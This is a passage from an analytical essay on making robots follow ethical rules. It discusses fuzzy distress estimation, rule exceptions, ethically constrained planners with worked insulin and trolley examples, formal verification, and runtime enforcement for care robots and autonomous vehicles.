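Distress is harder to determine. The robot estimates it from the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. It sorts each of these into three overlapping bands, which gives 81 combinations, and a table assigns low, medium or high distress to each. These levels count as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the robot averages them, giving more weight to the combinations that best fit the readings. In the worked example, the result is 0.635, which is above the 0.6 cut-off for high distress, so the robot opens the curtains for an undressed person.

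But 0.635 is slightly closer to the value for medium distress than to the value for high distress, and a cut-off of 0.65 would have kept the curtains closed. Assadi and Inverardi chose 0.6 because, on their graph, the area for high distress dominates above that point. The shape of a graph is a poor reason for exposing someone at a window. The cut-off should be the level of distress at which opening the curtains becomes the lesser harm, and fuzzy logic doesn't determine that level.

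The measurements may also fail to reflect how a person feels. A fever raises her temperature and heart rate without making her care about the curtains, and someone with normal readings may be quietly miserable. The method makes the cut-off visible, so that people can dispute it, and the clothing scores let each user set her own standard. But few families will be able to check a table of 81 combinations, so the rules lose some of the readability that was a reason for writing them down.

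### Disagreement and the next exception

When two principles conflict, Townsend and colleagues ask the people consulted which matters more in that setting. They expect this to fail sometimes, because more discussion may reveal a deeper disagreement than anyone had noticed, and people may have to live with some moral conflicts. In such cases, Townsend and colleagues would identify the disagreement and agree on a policy for proceeding without resolving it.

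Their own example is open to dispute. Many people would rather be upset for ten minutes than have the neighbours see them undressed, and some would feel differently the next morning. Software can't settle which exception should come first, because either order makes a consistent rule. To show what happens if both views are adopted, Getir Yaman and colleagues give the drone two rules with the same exceptions but opposite responses. When a person is nearby, one rule sends the drone home and the other makes it sound its alarm. The check reports that the drone can do neither. It can't determine which rule to delete, so people must decide whose view should prevail.

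Many moral expectations cause no such trouble. Townsend and colleagues also list rules requiring the robot to collect only the minimum personal information and to tell users when it is trying to read their emotions. People may argue about the details, but few would object to having these rules. Disputed cases are more like the refusal on the kitchen floor, where the decision remains controversial even after it is written as a rule.

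Even if people agree on every rule, the rules will not cover every case. Townsend and colleagues argue that turning a principle into rules is inherently incomplete. They cite the philosopher John Horty, who doubts that anyone could state a rule with all its exceptions, let alone learn it or reason with it. They prefer a short rule that people can keep adding to. For example, an added exception could let the robot open the curtains for an undressed user at night if the lights were off. Under another of their rules, the robot closes the curtains while the user is dressing unless she lives on the third floor or above, but this exception would fail if someone put up a tall building opposite.

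Nobody has a good test of when to stop adding exceptions to a rule. Townsend and colleagues would stop when it is reasonably obvious that further refinement adds nothing relevant, or when more work no longer increases confidence in the rule. This is sensible, but people may feel confident because they have run out of ideas, even if they have missed something that matters. Calinescu and colleagues list formal stopping criteria as an open problem.

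The revised fall rule still lacks an important exception. Under Getir Yaman and colleagues' definition of the language, the robot reads the measures in an "unless" clause as soon as the rule comes into force. Suppose the woman is awake when she falls, refuses help, and loses consciousness two minutes later. The robot has already classed her as responsive, and the one-minute ban has expired. The robot is now allowed to make the call but is not required to unless it registers a second fall. The designers could add a rule that requires a call whenever a person on the floor stops responding, and the robot would then have to keep checking on her. The whole-set check could have found this gap too, but only if someone had written down that a person might refuse help and then pass out.

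## Whether a planner can be made to respect them

If a rule simply forbids an action, a planner can respect it by removing that action from its options. Respecting rules is harder when two of them conflict, when an action is acceptable only as part of a larger plan, or when an action's outcome is uncertain. Researchers have designed planners for each of these problems, but the designs sometimes produce different results for the same case.

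*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) uses a case small enough to work out by hand. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will get more in two hours. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it. Each hour he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying. If he takes the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both of them live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die.

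Suppose a planner has to choose for Hal. Taking the insulin at once gives 0.15 + 0.15 + (2 × 0.1) = 0.5 expected deaths. If he waits an hour before taking it, he has a 60% chance of dying first and faces the risks of taking the insulin only if he survives, which gives 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8 expected deaths. If he never takes it, he has a 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 chance of surviving both hours, which gives 0.84 expected deaths.

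| Plan | Chance that Hal takes the insulin | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Take it at once | 100% | 0.50 |
| Wait an hour, then take it | 40% | 0.80 |
| Never take it | 0% | 0.84 |

### Ranking plans by what they break

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) presents a way for an unmanned aircraft to choose between bad options. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) explains how the resulting system, Ethan, works. Ethan does no ethical reasoning in normal flight, because its designers assume that engineers have already tested or verified the aircraft's ordinary behaviour. In exceptional circumstances, a separate planner proposes several plans, each labelled with the principles it would break, and Ethan chooses among them.

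Ethan's ethical policy is a list of principles in order of gravity. For an emergency landing, harming people is worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, gives the rule for comparing plans. One plan is worse than another if any of these holds:

- It breaks a principle and the other plan breaks none.
- Leaving aside the principles that both plans break, its worst breach is graver.
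- Their worst breaches are equally grave, but it breaks more principles.

In one of Dennis's scenarios, an aircraft can turn left and damage itself and some airport equipment, turn right and risk hitting people, or continue and risk hitting a manned aircraft. Every option breaks a principle, and the aircraft turns left.

The system is guaranteed to pick the most ethical plan available, "to the best of its beliefs". Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe one of the checks behind this guarantee. Software went through every combination of available landing sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on a public road only if no empty field was available. The guarantee covers the choice between plans, but it assumes that the planner has proposed a decent one and labelled them all correctly.

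The labels also leave out how likely a harm is. Suppose Hal's planner ranks "do not risk a death" above "do not steal". All three of his plans risk a death, so the first rule doesn't distinguish between them. Taking the insulin also breaks the rule against stealing, so the planner never takes it. Avoiding the theft adds 0.34 expected deaths, even though the designers ranked life above property. They could instead attach the label only when a death is more likely than not. Taking the insulin at once would then not get the label, because the chance that anyone dies is 40%, and the planner would choose it under the same ranking. But this moves the moral decision from the ranking to a threshold in the labelling, which people are probably less likely to read.

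*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) offers a newer version of ranking. Its program gives each property a priority, such as 100 for protecting life, 70 for respecting autonomy, 50 for truthfulness and 40 for privacy. It compares two actions at the highest priority first and moves down until one has fewer violations. If an attacker asks where someone is, the program ranks lying above telling the truth, because the truth would endanger a life. Nobody has to write an exception for lies that protect life, and the log still records the lie as a violation.

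Designers can also mark a property as hard, which means no benefit elsewhere can justify breaking it if another available action wouldn't break it. In Drechsler and Plump's example, non-discrimination is hard, so the program rejects a discriminatory action even if the alternative causes some inconvenience. If two actions break exactly the same properties, the program reports that the ethics don't determine which to choose. Drechsler and Plump think an arbitrary tie-breaker would create false certainty, which seems right.

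Planners with the same ranking can still choose differently. Suppose harming a passenger and harming a bystander are equally grave. One landing would injure a passenger, damage property and break two minor flying rules. Another would injure a bystander and kill a sheep. Under Dennis's rule, the worst breaches are equal, so the planner counts the principles each landing would breach and picks the second, which breaches two rather than four. Drechsler and Plump's program instead compares the landings on the next priority down, harm to animals, and picks the first because only the second causes such harm. A regulator who approved the ranking would also need to approve the method of comparison.

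### Judging the whole plan

A robot that judged each action separately by its immediate results might never move an injured patient, because moving hurts, even if treatment depends on it. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019), therefore judge whole plans. Designers give every action and every fact a number, which is negative if it is morally bad, zero if it is neutral and positive if it is good. Software can then apply any of six tests:

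- **Duty:** no action in the plan is bad in itself.
- **Utility:** the robot could not have reached a better final outcome.
- **Do no harm:** leaving out some of the plan's actions would not have removed any harm in the outcome.
- **Asimov's first law:** no other plan would have avoided any harm in the outcome.
- **No harm as a means:** the plan does not use a harm to reach its goal.
- **Double effect:** the plan passes the tests of duty and of no harm as a means, its goal includes something good and nothing bad, and its outcome is good on balance.

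Lindner and colleagues try the tests on two standard dilemmas. In one, pulling a lever diverts a runaway tram from five people towards one. In the other, pushing a man off a footbridge stops the tram and kills him. Applying their definitions gives these verdicts:

| Test | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Utility | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
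| Do no harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Asimov's first law | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| No harm as a means | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Double effect | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Double effect matches many people's intuitions about both cases, and the software can explain its verdict. It rejects the push because pushing is bad in itself and because the man's death is the means of saving the others.

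Some of these tests are much harder to compute than others. The software can check duty by reading through the plan once, but to check do no harm it may have to consider combinations of actions. If a robot traps someone by locking a door with both a key and a bolt, the person would still be trapped if either action were left out, so the software has to leave out both to find that the plan caused the harm. A plan with 20 actions has more than a million such combinations. Lindner and colleagues prove that do no harm, no harm as a means and double effect are all co-NP-complete, like working out what a set of SLEEC rules requires. For utility and Asimov's first law, the software has to search through everything else the robot could have done. Those tests are PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder still. These results describe worst cases, and a care robot's plans may be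 short enough that the difficulty doesn't matter much.

The tests also depend on how designers describe causes and effects. Dennis and Fisher built a smart home that followed double effect and found that it would not evacuate people from a fire at night. They had given people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. The good clearly outweighed the bad, but double effect forbids using a bad thing as the means to a good one, and people needed the lights on to see the way out.

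The designers of the smart home knew the field well and still missed this, so Dennis and Fisher don't think it is enough for the people affected to approve a system's values. The team that built it couldn't agree on a repair at first. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further result of the lights being on, rather than as a means. This changes only the description, not the house or the moral theory. Designers of the kitchen robot could likewise redescribe overriding the woman's refusal. Double effect forbids the call if they describe overriding her as the means by which help arrives, but may permit it if they describe it as a side effect of calling.

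A planner can also follow its rules at every step and still fail to keep a commitment. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) simulates a rescue vehicle whose user has told it to fetch John before a deadline. On the way, it comes across another victim, Sheila. One version of the planner combines a score for rescues with a rule against crossing hazardous ground. It takes a safe route to Sheila and misses John's deadline. The basic scoring rule compares the present with the moment after the vehicle picks up the new victim, so it can leave out a death that the detour causes later. A "dutiful" version first checks whether it could still save John after the detour. It refuses the detour, rescues him, and then picks up a third victim, Max. The designers had to add this commitment separately because it didn't follow from the score and the safety rule.

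### Maximising reward within a moral limit

Ethan's ranking and Lindner and colleagues' tests treat the results of a plan as certain. Hal's results are uncertain, and moral theories offer limited help with uncertainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, critics have accused both consequentialism and deontology of having no plausible way to deal with it.

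Engineers' standard model for such choices is the Markov decision process. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) explains its four parts: the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and the reward for each action. Its solution is a policy, which gives an action for every state. The model assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. If the woman refused help ten minutes ago, the present state must therefore include her refusal for any rule about it to have an effect.

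A model that is too coarse can also cause harm. Nashed and colleagues imagine an electricity company whose planner can set prices only at "high" or "low". Customers will sometimes pay the high price when a normal price would have been best, because the planner's model doesn't include it.

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), add a moral limit to this model. The planner looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward *V*(π), but only among policies for which ρ(π) is true. Here ρ is a moral principle that classes each whole policy as moral or immoral. The task stays in the reward and the ethics stays in ρ, so a large enough reward can't buy a breach. They encode simplified versions of three ethical theories:

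- **Divine command theory:** designers list forbidden states, and the policy must have no chance of entering any of them.
- **Prima facie duties:** each neglected duty carries a penalty, and the expected total must not exceed a set tolerance.
- **Virtue ethics:** designers supply examples of how a good agent behaves, and in each state the policy may choose only an action found in those examples.

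To solve the problem, the software describes a policy by how often it is expected to take each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. All three limits are then linear, so ordinary linear programming can find the best policy that meets them. The guarantee is stronger than Ethan's in that it covers the whole course of events and the probabilities along the way, but it still holds only within the model.

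Svegliato and colleagues define the "price of morality" as the largest loss of expected reward, over all states, when a planner obeys the limit rather than following the best policy that ignores ethics. Suppose Hal's planner aims to minimise deaths and a flat ban forbids it to take the insulin. The ban adds 0.34 expected deaths if there are two hours to go and 0.1 if there is one, so the price of morality is 0.34. The name is misleading here because saving lives is also a moral aim, and it counts as the "task" only because the designer put it in the reward.

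A softer limit gives a stranger result. Suppose the designer allows at most a 40% chance of taking the insulin, by giving theft a penalty of 1 and setting the tolerance at 0.4. (This ignores the lower weight on later actions.) Taking the insulin immediately would break this limit. Among plans that don't choose actions at random, the best remaining one is to wait an hour and then take it. Few people would defend this plan, because it gives Hal a 60% risk of death and meets the limit only because he will often die before he can steal.

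Svegliato and colleagues' method also allows random policies, and the best policy within the limit is one of these. The planner takes the insulin at once with a 40% chance and otherwise never takes it, which gives (0.4 × 0.5) + (0.6 × 0.84) = 0.704 expected deaths. But this policy leaves to chance whether Hal may try to save himself. Kolker and colleagues exclude random policies, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in an ethical decision.

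### The price of morality on the road

Svegliato and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car that makes three journeys through a city. The car can drive 10 mph below the speed limit, at the limit or 10 mph above it, and pedestrian traffic is heavy one time in five. Since the reward depends on journey time, the "price of morality", meaning the reward lost by following the ethical constraints, comes mostly from slower trips.

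| Moral limit | Price of morality on the three journeys |
|---|---|
| Never exceed the speed limit | 15–20% |
| Also slow down in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21–28% |
| Duties, with a tolerance of 3 | 16–24% |
| Duties, with a tolerance of 9 | 7–19% |
| Copy cautious drivers | 21–28% |
| Also copy drivers who avoid highways and crowded places | 30–94% |

The car without ethics always speeds, so the first row measures only the performance lost by obeying the law. Copying cautious drivers reduces performance on every journey by exactly as much as the prohibitions in the second row, because the examples and the prohibitions require the same speeds. The examples come from virtue ethics and the prohibitions from divine command theory, so what designers put into a framework seems to matter more than the moral theory it is named after.

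The planner deliberately uses the tolerance for neglected duties to save time. With a tolerance of 9, the car sometimes speeds on the first road when few pedestrians are about. This would surprise someone who takes "tolerance" to mean a margin for accidents.

Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to program the car so that it would drive too fast for the conditions at most once on average and never speed among heavy pedestrian traffic. The experts tried two methods. When they set duties and a tolerance, every policy met the requirements and was as fast as the requirements allowed. When they adjusted the rewards instead, most policies were too slow or broke the requirements. Setting duties took 24 minutes on average, and adjusting rewards took 45.

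This supports keeping ethics separate from the task, as did Baum and colleagues' example of the hospital robot, but seven people is a small sample. The test also suited the method, because a limit of breaking a rule "at most once on average" has the same form as a tolerance. A family is unlikely to state its wishes about a care robot in that form.

None of these limits determines who should bear the danger. *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023) addresses this with a planner that estimates the risk each possible path imposes on each road user. It calculates this risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm the collision would do. The planner then combines five principles: keep the total risk low, protect the person at greatest risk, treat people equally, take account of who is responsible for the danger,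 and keep risk below a maximum acceptable level.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car can pass a cyclist closely or move out towards oncoming traffic. Passing closely gives the cyclist a risk of 5 and the car's passenger a risk of 1, while moving out gives each of them 3.5. The close pass has the lower total risk, 6 against 7, but it exposes the cyclist to more risk than either person would face if the car moved out. If the planner adds the greatest individual risk, multiplied by a weight *w*, to the total, the scores are 6 + 5*w* and 7 + 3.5*w*, so the car moves out once *w* exceeds two-thirds. The designers have to choose this weight, which sets how much extra total risk people should accept to protect the person most exposed. Few passengers would recognise that choice in a settings file, but they could understand it from an example like this.

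### Letting moral theories argue

Kolker and colleagues' planner is for people who can't agree on one moral theory. It builds on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's procedure of hypothetical retrospection, which judges a decision by imagining how it would look after each possible outcome. Suppose a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it will have reason to regret the missed chance, but it will have no reason to regret researching the drug, even if the research fails, because the risk was worth taking at the time.

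The planner turns this into a series of steps:

1. It treats each possible outcome of a plan as an argument that the plan was the right choice.
2. For each moral theory, it looks for objections. An outcome of another plan counts as an objection if the theory prefers that outcome and also preferred the other plan beforehand. Bad luck alone is therefore no objection.
3. It adds up the probabilities of the outcomes that face an objection, separately for each theory, and sums the results. Kolker and colleagues call this the plan's non-acceptability.
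4. It chooses the plan with the lowest non-acceptability.

The Hal example uses a utilitarian theory that counts deaths and an absolute theory under which any chance of theft is wrong. Before any argument starts, the planner discards each plan that another plan beats on one theory and at least equals on the rest. This removes the plan of waiting an hour and then taking the insulin, because taking it at once causes fewer expected deaths and both plans are equally wrong under the absolute theory. Waiting first was the best plan under the 40% limit because it made Hal less likely to steal, but that reduction makes no difference under the absolute theory.

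Two plans remain. If Hal never takes the insulin, the utilitarian theory objects to every outcome in which he dies, which gives a score of 0.84. If he takes it at once, the absolute theory objects to every outcome, because all of them involve theft, which gives a score of 1. When the two theories rank equally, the planner therefore never takes the insulin. (The printed formula counts each objection separately, whereas the diagram counts only whether an outcome faces one. The scores differ, but the choice doesn't.)

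This more elaborate method reaches the same verdict as a flat ban, with the same 0.34 expected deaths, because it weighs an objection by its probability and ignores its gravity. A certain theft therefore counts for more than an 84% chance of death. People who find this unacceptable can rank the utilitarian theory first, which blocks the objection to theft, and the planner then takes the insulin at once with a score of 0. Ranking the ban first instead gives a score of 0 to never taking the insulin, and even the seemingly neutral choice of ranking the two equally clearly affects who lives.

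In a larger version of the case, the planner does steal. Hal has to wait 200 minutes and has a 60% chance of dying in every ten minutes, so he will almost certainly die if he waits. He has a 20% chance of being arrested on the way to Carla's house. When the planner gives Hal's and Carla's welfare equal rank, it chooses theft with a score of 0.109. Adding the absolute ban raises the score to 0.237 but doesn't change the plan. If another theory permits theft with compensation, Hal leaves as much money as he can, and the score is 0.147.

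This looks more sensible, but apparently because the theft is likely to fail, which shouldn't make it easier to justify. The ban applies only to outcomes in which Hal steals, and he usually dies before he can. It adds 0.128 to the score, which matches the chance that he avoids arrest and survives the first two ten-minute steps (0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4). If he were certain to reach the insulin, the ban would add 1, and waiting would probably win again.

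The planner can also pursue an ordinary goal within a budget. Kolker and colleagues give the example of a system that manages a company's investments. If ethics were its only goal, it might donate to charity until the company went bankrupt. A budget lets it donate for a while and then return to its task.

Speed is a more practical obstacle. The larger insulin case has only 286 combinations of state and time, and a laptop solved each version in under a tenth of a second. But the number of possible histories can grow exponentially, and Kolker and colleagues recommend their algorithm for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. Deciding what to do about one fall might be such a problem, but planning a whole day of care probably isn't.

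### When every option breaks a rule

A planner may find that none of its options is permissible. The kitchen robot's first rules had this effect when a refusal and a smoke alarm coincided. The methods respond differently:

| Method | Result when no plan is permissible |
|---|---|
| Dennis and colleagues' ranking | Chooses the plan with the least grave breach |
| Drechsler and Plump's hard rules | Reports that no action is admissible |
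| Lindner and colleagues' tests | Reject every plan, with no order among them |
| Svegliato and colleagues' moral limit | Returns no policy |
| Kolker and colleagues' argument | Chooses the plan with the lowest non-acceptability |

It is useful for a planner to return no answer while engineers are still designing the machine. Svegliato and colleagues call a system "unrealizable" if no policy satisfies its moral principle. They want its developers to reconsider the moral implications and, if it is safe, to change the model or the ethical settings. If the planner always returned the least bad option, developers might not notice that its task and its ethics can't be combined.

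Once the machine is at work, a planner that returns no plan is much less useful. An aircraft that is losing height will come down somewhere, and a care robot without a plan leaves the woman on the floor and calls no one. Designers who use strict limits therefore need to choose a default in advance, just as they do for when the robot phones the daughter and she doesn't answer. They would need to make the same decision for a fallback outside the planner.

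The program can also choose an action when its designers meant it to reject every option. In Drechsler and Plump's printed code, the function that compares two actions first checks whether only one of them breaks a hard rule. If both do, it compares them by priority and may return a winner. The framework is supposed to report that neither is admissible, but a programmer who reused this function without the rest of the framework would get a machine that broke a hard rule whenever every option broke one.

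Methods that always choose a plan should at least record when they found no permissible one. Kolker and colleagues' score partly does this, since any value above zero signals a dilemma. Ethan's labels also contain this information, if someone stores them. Without such a record, the daughter would know that the robot had called an ambulance, but not whether that plan was permissible or only the least bad breach.

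## Whether a guarantee holds for the machine at work

Planning software can guarantee that a robot will follow its rules only within a model of the world. Engineers can go further by proving that the robot's whole design follows the rules and by adding software that enforces them while the robot works. But a person relying on the robot in her kitchen needs it to follow the rules there, which is harder to show.

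### What a proof covers

Formal verification is a mathematical check that every behaviour of a model satisfies a stated requirement. Engineers describe the robot's design as a set of states and the events that move it between them. Software then explores every path through the model. If a path breaks the requirement, the software prints it as a counterexample, and if none does, the engineers have a proof. The check covers rare combinations, such as a smoke alarm that sounds 90 seconds after a refusal, which trials might not produce for years.

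The proof covers only what the model contains, and only while the model's assumptions hold. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop held in 2024, recommends stating both what the system assumes and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. A proof about the care robot might assume that its detector reports every fall within ten seconds and that the phone has a signal, so the proof wouldn't apply if the detector missed a fall.

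To check a robot against SLEEC rules, engineers draw its design in RoboChart, a diagram language for robots. Software translates the diagram and the rules into the same timed notation and compares them. Ordinary comparisons work poorly because they can't distinguish the abilities a robot needs for its task from those it uses to perceive its surroundings. A rule for hot rooms, for example, shouldn't require the robot to have a thermometer if it can get the temperature from the thermostat. Getir Yaman and colleagues therefore devised a comparison that treats the facts a robot looks up differently from the actions it must take.

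### A fall before dinner

Calinescu and colleagues show what such a check can find. They imagine a design for the ALMI robot in which the engineers have inadvertently given the robot's current task priority over an emergency. The robot must call for help within four minutes of a fall if the user assents. The software produces this counterexample:

| Minutes since the fall | What happens |
|---|---|
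| Before the fall | The robot announces the meal and starts fetching ingredients |
| 0 | The user falls |
| 3 | The robot abandons the fetching |
| 5 | The user assents, and the robot calls for help |

The call comes a minute late because the robot takes three minutes to stop fetching and two more to get an answer and call. Neither delay alone would break the rule. A tester who staged a fall while the robot was idle would probably have seen a call after two minutes and passed the design.

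Calinescu and colleagues say that the engineers must stop a non-critical task from delaying the response, but don't report a corrected design that passes the check. There are two obvious repairs. The engineers could make a fall interrupt the fetching at once, which would bring the call forward to minute two. Or they could give the robot at most two minutes to put things down, which would just meet the deadline. The first is better for the person who has fallen, unless the interruption makes the robot drop something dangerous beside her, such as a glass jar. The engineers would have to run the check again after either repair.

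A design that passed would still not protect a refusal. Suppose the robot responds at once but needs two minutes to get an answer. If the woman refuses, the robot learns this at minute two, after the revised rule's one-minute ban on calling has ended, so it could call immediately without breaking the rule. The proof would be correct, but the rule allows too little time for the robot to get an answer.

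### Enforcing the rules as the robot works

Runtime enforcement uses a separate program that watches the working system and changes its actions when a rule would be broken. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, published in April 2026, presents one called SLEEC@run.time for the rehabilitation robot with nine rules. The robot's patients have diabetes, and one rule covers a patient who asks for food between meals. The robot explains why they can't eat yet, unless their blood sugar is low, in which case it gives them an approved snack and informs a nurse. The enforcer handles the request in four steps:

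1. **Monitor:** it collects the robot's data and turns them into the conditions that the rules mention. Here it needs the patient's request, the time of day and the glucose reading from the patient's smartwatch.
2. **Analyse:** it runs an executable version of the rules to find which clause applies.
3. **Plan:** it produces the resulting obligations, which are to give the snack and inform the nurse. An obligation can include a delay, or a deadline with a fallback.
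4. **Execute:** it translates the obligations into tasks and sends them to the robot's own task manager, which puts them ahead of anything it had planned.

The enforcer doesn't replace the robot's planner, and staff can load new rules while the robot is running.

The researchers tested the enforcer on 750 cases with randomly chosen conditions, and it produced the expected obligation every time. The obligation reached the robot after 76 milliseconds on average and 104 at most, including the time messages took to travel over Wi-Fi. Running the rules took less than 2 milliseconds.

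A second test measured how the delay grows with the number of rules. The researchers generated 110 artificial rule sets, from 10 rules with two clauses each to 60 rules with 20, and ran 50 cases on each. The time needed to run the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, and was under 300 milliseconds with around 300 clauses. The largest real rule set they used for comparison, for a car, has 39 rules, and artificial sets of about that size took 15 milliseconds. Speed is therefore unlikely to be a reason against enforcing ethical rules.

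### What the 750 cases leave out

The researchers deliberately fed the enforcer simulated sensor readings so that the robot's own perception wouldn't affect the results. This is a sensible way to test an enforcer, but it provides no evidence about whether the robot can tell when a patient is asleep, distressed or in pain.

The expected answers also came from the same rules, so a match shows that the enforcer applies the rules as its designers interpreted them, but not that their interpretation is right. For example, the printed code follows the nested reading of "unless" rather than the one in the paper's text, which could affect the robot's mealtime rule. If a patient isn't ready to eat, the robot reminds them, with three exceptions in this order: the patient is asleep, is in dream sleep, or is at risk of dangerously low blood sugar, in which case the robot alerts a nurse. If the code for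 three exceptions works like the printed version for two, an awake patient at risk gets only a reminder. All 750 cases matched, and they very probably included such patients.

Four computing researchers, all of whom had published on SLEEC rules, reviewed the rule set. They made useful suggestions, including a new rule for patients who complain of being tired. But the group included no nurses, patients or lawyers, who might have asked why a patient at risk of low blood sugar wasn't the first case in the mealtime rule.

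The researchers also tried the enforcer on ARI, a humanoid robot, with the rule about exercises. ARI carried out the right obligations, but the prototype doesn't yet implement time limits. This is a serious omission because the fault in the ALMI design was a missed time limit. The 76 milliseconds also cover only the time until the robot receives its orders. The robot must then reach a stable state before it can safely switch tasks, which could take three minutes if its arms are full of ingredients.

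### From the enforcer's errors to the patient's

With no failures in 750 cases, we can be 95% confident that the enforcer's true error rate is below about 3/750, or 0.4%. This bound holds only for cases like those in the test, where conditions were drawn at random and readings were always correct.

Suppose the care robot uses an equally good enforcer, but its responsiveness detector is wrong 5% of the time. The enforcer will then apply the correct rule to false information, and the robot will take the wrong action in about 5% of the cases that depend on responsiveness. Adding an enforcer error rate of 0.4% brings the total to about 5.4%. A perfect enforcer would therefore lower the total by only about 0.4 percentage points, while halving the detector's errors would lower it by about 2.5.

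Asking again may not help much, because the robot's errors probably aren't independent. If it can't hear her because the tap is running, it won't hear her the second time either. If the errors were independent, a robot that asked three times and went with the majority would be wrong only 0.7% of the time.

The 5% also combines two mistakes with different consequences. Suppose 1,000 people on the floor don't assent to a call, 900 because they are awake and refusing and 100 because they are unconscious. A detector that is wrong 5% of the time for both groups will treat 45 of the refusals as silence, so the robot will call against those people's wishes. It will also treat five unconscious people as responsive, and the rules won't require the robot to call for them. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* gives a similar example from driving. A car that mistakes a give-way sign for a stop sign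 stops unnecessarily, but one that mistakes it for a 30 mph limit may not give way.

### Errors of perception

More elaborate enforcers have the same weakness. In *Mechanical Conscience*, Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026) propose a filter that weighs how much it changes the robot's action against how severe the remaining violations are. This could suit a rule about speed or distance better than simple blocking does, although a phone call is either made or not. But the filter measures violations from the robot's estimate of its situation, so it makes the wrong correction when that estimate is wrong.

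One remedy is to include the detector's errors in the proof. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) measures how often a detector mistakes each situation for each of the others, and adds those rates to the model of the system. The guarantee then becomes a probability. For example, engineers might prove that the robot calls for help 95% of the time when a person is unconscious, rather than always. This is less reassuring but more accurate, and a family can compare it with how often a human carer would call for help.

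The rates still depend on the data used to measure them. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* warns that test data may not represent the world in which a system will work. For example, the data can underrepresent people carrying umbrellas. The paper also describes a system that mistakes a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian crossing the road. A care robot could similarly mistake a person on television for someone in the room.

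*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticises several earlier methods for lacking formal guarantees about perception errors when test data are limited. In the conformal approach it favours, a detector returns a set of possible answers that includes the true one at a chosen rate. If the robot can't tell whether the woman is refusing or unconscious, the set contains both. The robot can then comply with both clauses of the revised fall rule by waiting one minute and calling an ambulance before the fourth. But this means a woman who refuses gets an ambulance anyway whenever the robot is unsure.

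In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (September 2026) present a method that corrects perception while the machine is working. They applied it to simulated cars that use a camera to follow their lane and keep their distance from the car ahead. They first train a network to work out which real situations could have produced a given camera estimate. While driving, the car acts on the riskiest of these. For instance, if the camera puts the next car 30 metres away in fog, and the true distance could be anything from 20 to 40, the controller behaves as if it were 20.

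The correction kept the car safe in 33 of 45 previously unsafe scenarios (73%) and made journeys only 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues think it failed in the other 12 because the network's set of possible situations didn't always include the true one. This is good progress for driving, but the correction is reliable only when the range of errors it allows for includes the actual error.

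The method is harder to apply to a moral choice. A shorter distance to the next car is always riskier, so the software can rank the possibilities. Before the robot can do the same for the woman on the floor, someone has to decide whether it is worse to leave an unconscious person without help or to override a refusal. Most people would probably say it is worse to leave the person without help. The robot would then treat every unclear answer as a sign of unconsciousness, and people with weak voices would find it hard to refuse.

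### Errors in the model

Even with perfect sensors, the robot or its surroundings may behave differently from the model, a problem researchers call the reality gap. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* includes a case study of a robot arm for catching space debris, in which engineers checked 20 requirements by proof and runtime monitoring. Some requirements that looked satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

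Homes probably make this problem worse. CfAA's *safe assistive care robots* (2026), from a research centre at York, contrasts carefully controlled factories with homes, where people move unpredictably and furniture gets rearranged. Factory staff can keep the floor as the model describes it, but a care robot's makers can't expect the woman's kitchen to stay that way. They could limit their guarantee to certain conditions, such as good lighting and one person in the room, but someone would then have to notice when those conditions failed.

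*Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) uses software to do part of this job. A monitor compares what the robot does, event by event, with the model that engineers analysed during design. If the robot does something the model doesn't allow, the monitor reports it at once. People can then no longer rely on the model's predictions, though the robot hasn't necessarily broken a rule.

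As long as the robot keeps to the model, the monitor checks every future the model still allows and reports whether a requirement is now certain to hold, certain to fail or still open. Ferrando and colleagues tried this on a simulated rover that inspects a nuclear waste store and must return to the entrance if it finds high radiation. After such a reading, the monitor reported that the mission could no longer succeed, and the rover aborted it two events later. In the kitchen, a version that handled deadlines could alert the daughter as soon as the robot could no longer call within four minutes.

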